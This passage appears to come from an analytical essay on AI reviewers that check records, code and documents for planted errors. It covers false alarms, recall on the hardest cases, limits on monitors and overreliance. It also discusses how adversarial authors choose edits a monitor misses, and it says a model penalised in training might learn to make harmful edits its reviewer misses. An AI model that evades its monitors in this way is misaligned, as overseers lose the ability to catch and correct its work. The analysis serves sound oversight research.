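P(correct) × savings − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

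If the only cost of a false alarm is the staff time spent checking it, a real find has to save about 67 times the cost of one check (1 / 0.015) to break even. Catching a tampered contract could easily save that much. But a person who has just dismissed 60 false alarms may not look very carefully at the next one.

The table also shows that about 1 in 4,000 unflagged documents has been tampered with, compared with 1 in 1,000 documents before the review. A document with a clean report is therefore about four times less likely to have been tampered with, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

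If a second, independent reviewer with the same error rates had to confirm each alarm, about 31 alarms would remain, 6 of them real, but recall would fall to 58%.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,300, and most experiments are too small to measure a rate that low. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on records of a customer support agent. The model raised no false alarms on 100 clean records, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If the true rate were 3.6% and one record in 1,000 had a fault, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Showing by the same method that the rate is below 1 in 1,300 would take nearly 5,000 clean records without a false alarm.

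### Average recall and the hardest cases

The 76% in this calculation is an average over errors that experts chose for FIND. For any test with several types of error,

average recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where rᵢ is the recall on type i and wᵢ is that type's share of the test. The experimenters set the shares. An author who wants an edit to go unnoticed can put all the weight on the type with the lowest recall, and the average then says little about the reviewer's chances.

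Mohammadi's results show how average recall can be misleading. The experiment had six types of planted fault in equal numbers, and the model's average recall was 86%. It caught every fault of four types and 96% of a fifth, but only 18% of those where the agent's reply contained an invented promise. Even the 18% is misleading, because the model caught one of the four invented promises every time and the other three in only 1 of 42 cases combined.

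An author of adversarial edits who doesn't know a reviewer's weaknesses may get edits past it no more often than average. But having many edits to choose from helps if the author can find out which ones the reviewer misses. If a reviewer had an independent 76% chance of catching each of ten edits, it would miss at least one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.76¹⁰). The relevant figure is therefore recall on the hardest cases the author could find. Contractors in the CriticGPT study were asked to choose bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which was a step toward measuring this.

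For some edits, no reviewer could do well. Xu gives a limit for any monitor that sees only one record:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the clean and altered records differ as groups. It is 0 if every possible record is equally likely to come from either group, and 1 if no record could come from both. If TV is 0.2, even a perfect reviewer would score at most 60%. Giving the reviewer more information, such as a reference copy, can raise this limit, but using a better model cannot.

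Models can also fall well short of the limit. In one version of Xu's task, every leaked detail was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program scored 100%, while nine models averaged 60.9%. Adding an instruction to check the kind of detail raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. So some of the hardest cases for today's reviewers are hard largely because their instructions don't say what to check.

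### Is an imperfect reviewer better than none?

The best argument for using imperfect AI reviewers is that the alternative is often no review. Nobody would otherwise read 100,000 extra pull requests a day, and even careful readers miss a lot, as the contractors in the CriticGPT study did.

Reviewers are also improving quickly, as the FIND results show. Training them for the task can help too. Rahman and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find mistakes in agents' records, and it did better than the much larger general-purpose models.

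Checking may also be easier than writing, which would help reviewers keep up with writers of equal ability. Pandit and colleagues found that when models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. But chance explains part of this difference, because a random guess of right or wrong is correct half the time.

A reviewer can deter tampering without catching all of it. Suppose an author gains G if an edit goes unnoticed and loses L if someone catches it. With a 76% chance of being caught, the author gains on average only if G is more than about three times L (0.76 / 0.24). With a 2% chance, the author gains on average unless L is at least 49 times G. Deterrence thus depends on recall for the edit the author would choose, and on someone following up on the reviewer's alarm. The experiments above do not measure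 deterrence, because the experimenters planted their errors regardless of the risk of detection.

It is also unclear how deterrence would apply to an AI model. If developers penalize a model during training for harmful edits a reviewer catches, it may learn to stop making harmful edits or to make ones the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that their coding model is learning to avoid its own checks, but they have no clean way to measure this.

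The opposing argument is that a clean report makes people trust the reviewer more than they should. Suppose people reading a document closely would catch 50% of the edits of some type, and a model would catch 18%. If people keep reading as closely as before and the misses are independent, the two together catch 59%. If people trust the model and stop reading, detection falls from 50% to 18%. The model's recall is the same in both cases, so a company cannot tell from a benchmark score whether introducing the model makes the company safer.

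Some evidence suggests that people rely on AI too much. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. A team can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than an unaided person, so this doesn't show that AI made people worse. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk of their own reviewer, although they have seen fewer cases of merged code needing later bug fixes.

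Models also report no problems when they should admit that they can't tell. Xu let monitors answer that they could not verify a record, but they did so in only 12.6% of the cases where verification was impossible. Two leading models also reviewed an early version of Xu's test and approved all 40 of its topics, but a simple statistical check then revealed a bias in the test that invalidated three of its findings.

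Writers improve along with reviewers. Pandit and colleagues tested three models as both writers and reviewers, and all three most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest writer. The errors GPT-5 planted in scientific papers were also harder to find than Gemini's. These comparisons cover very few models, and none follows writers and reviewers over several generations, so they can't show which is improving faster.

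The case for using these reviewers seems strong where nobody would otherwise read the material, as long as someone has time to check what they flag. It is much weaker where a model would replace a careful human reader, especially if the author of the text could gain from an error. Measuring how much less people read after a reviewer reports no problems would help settle the disagreement, as would testing each new reviewer against edits chosen by a model of the same generation.
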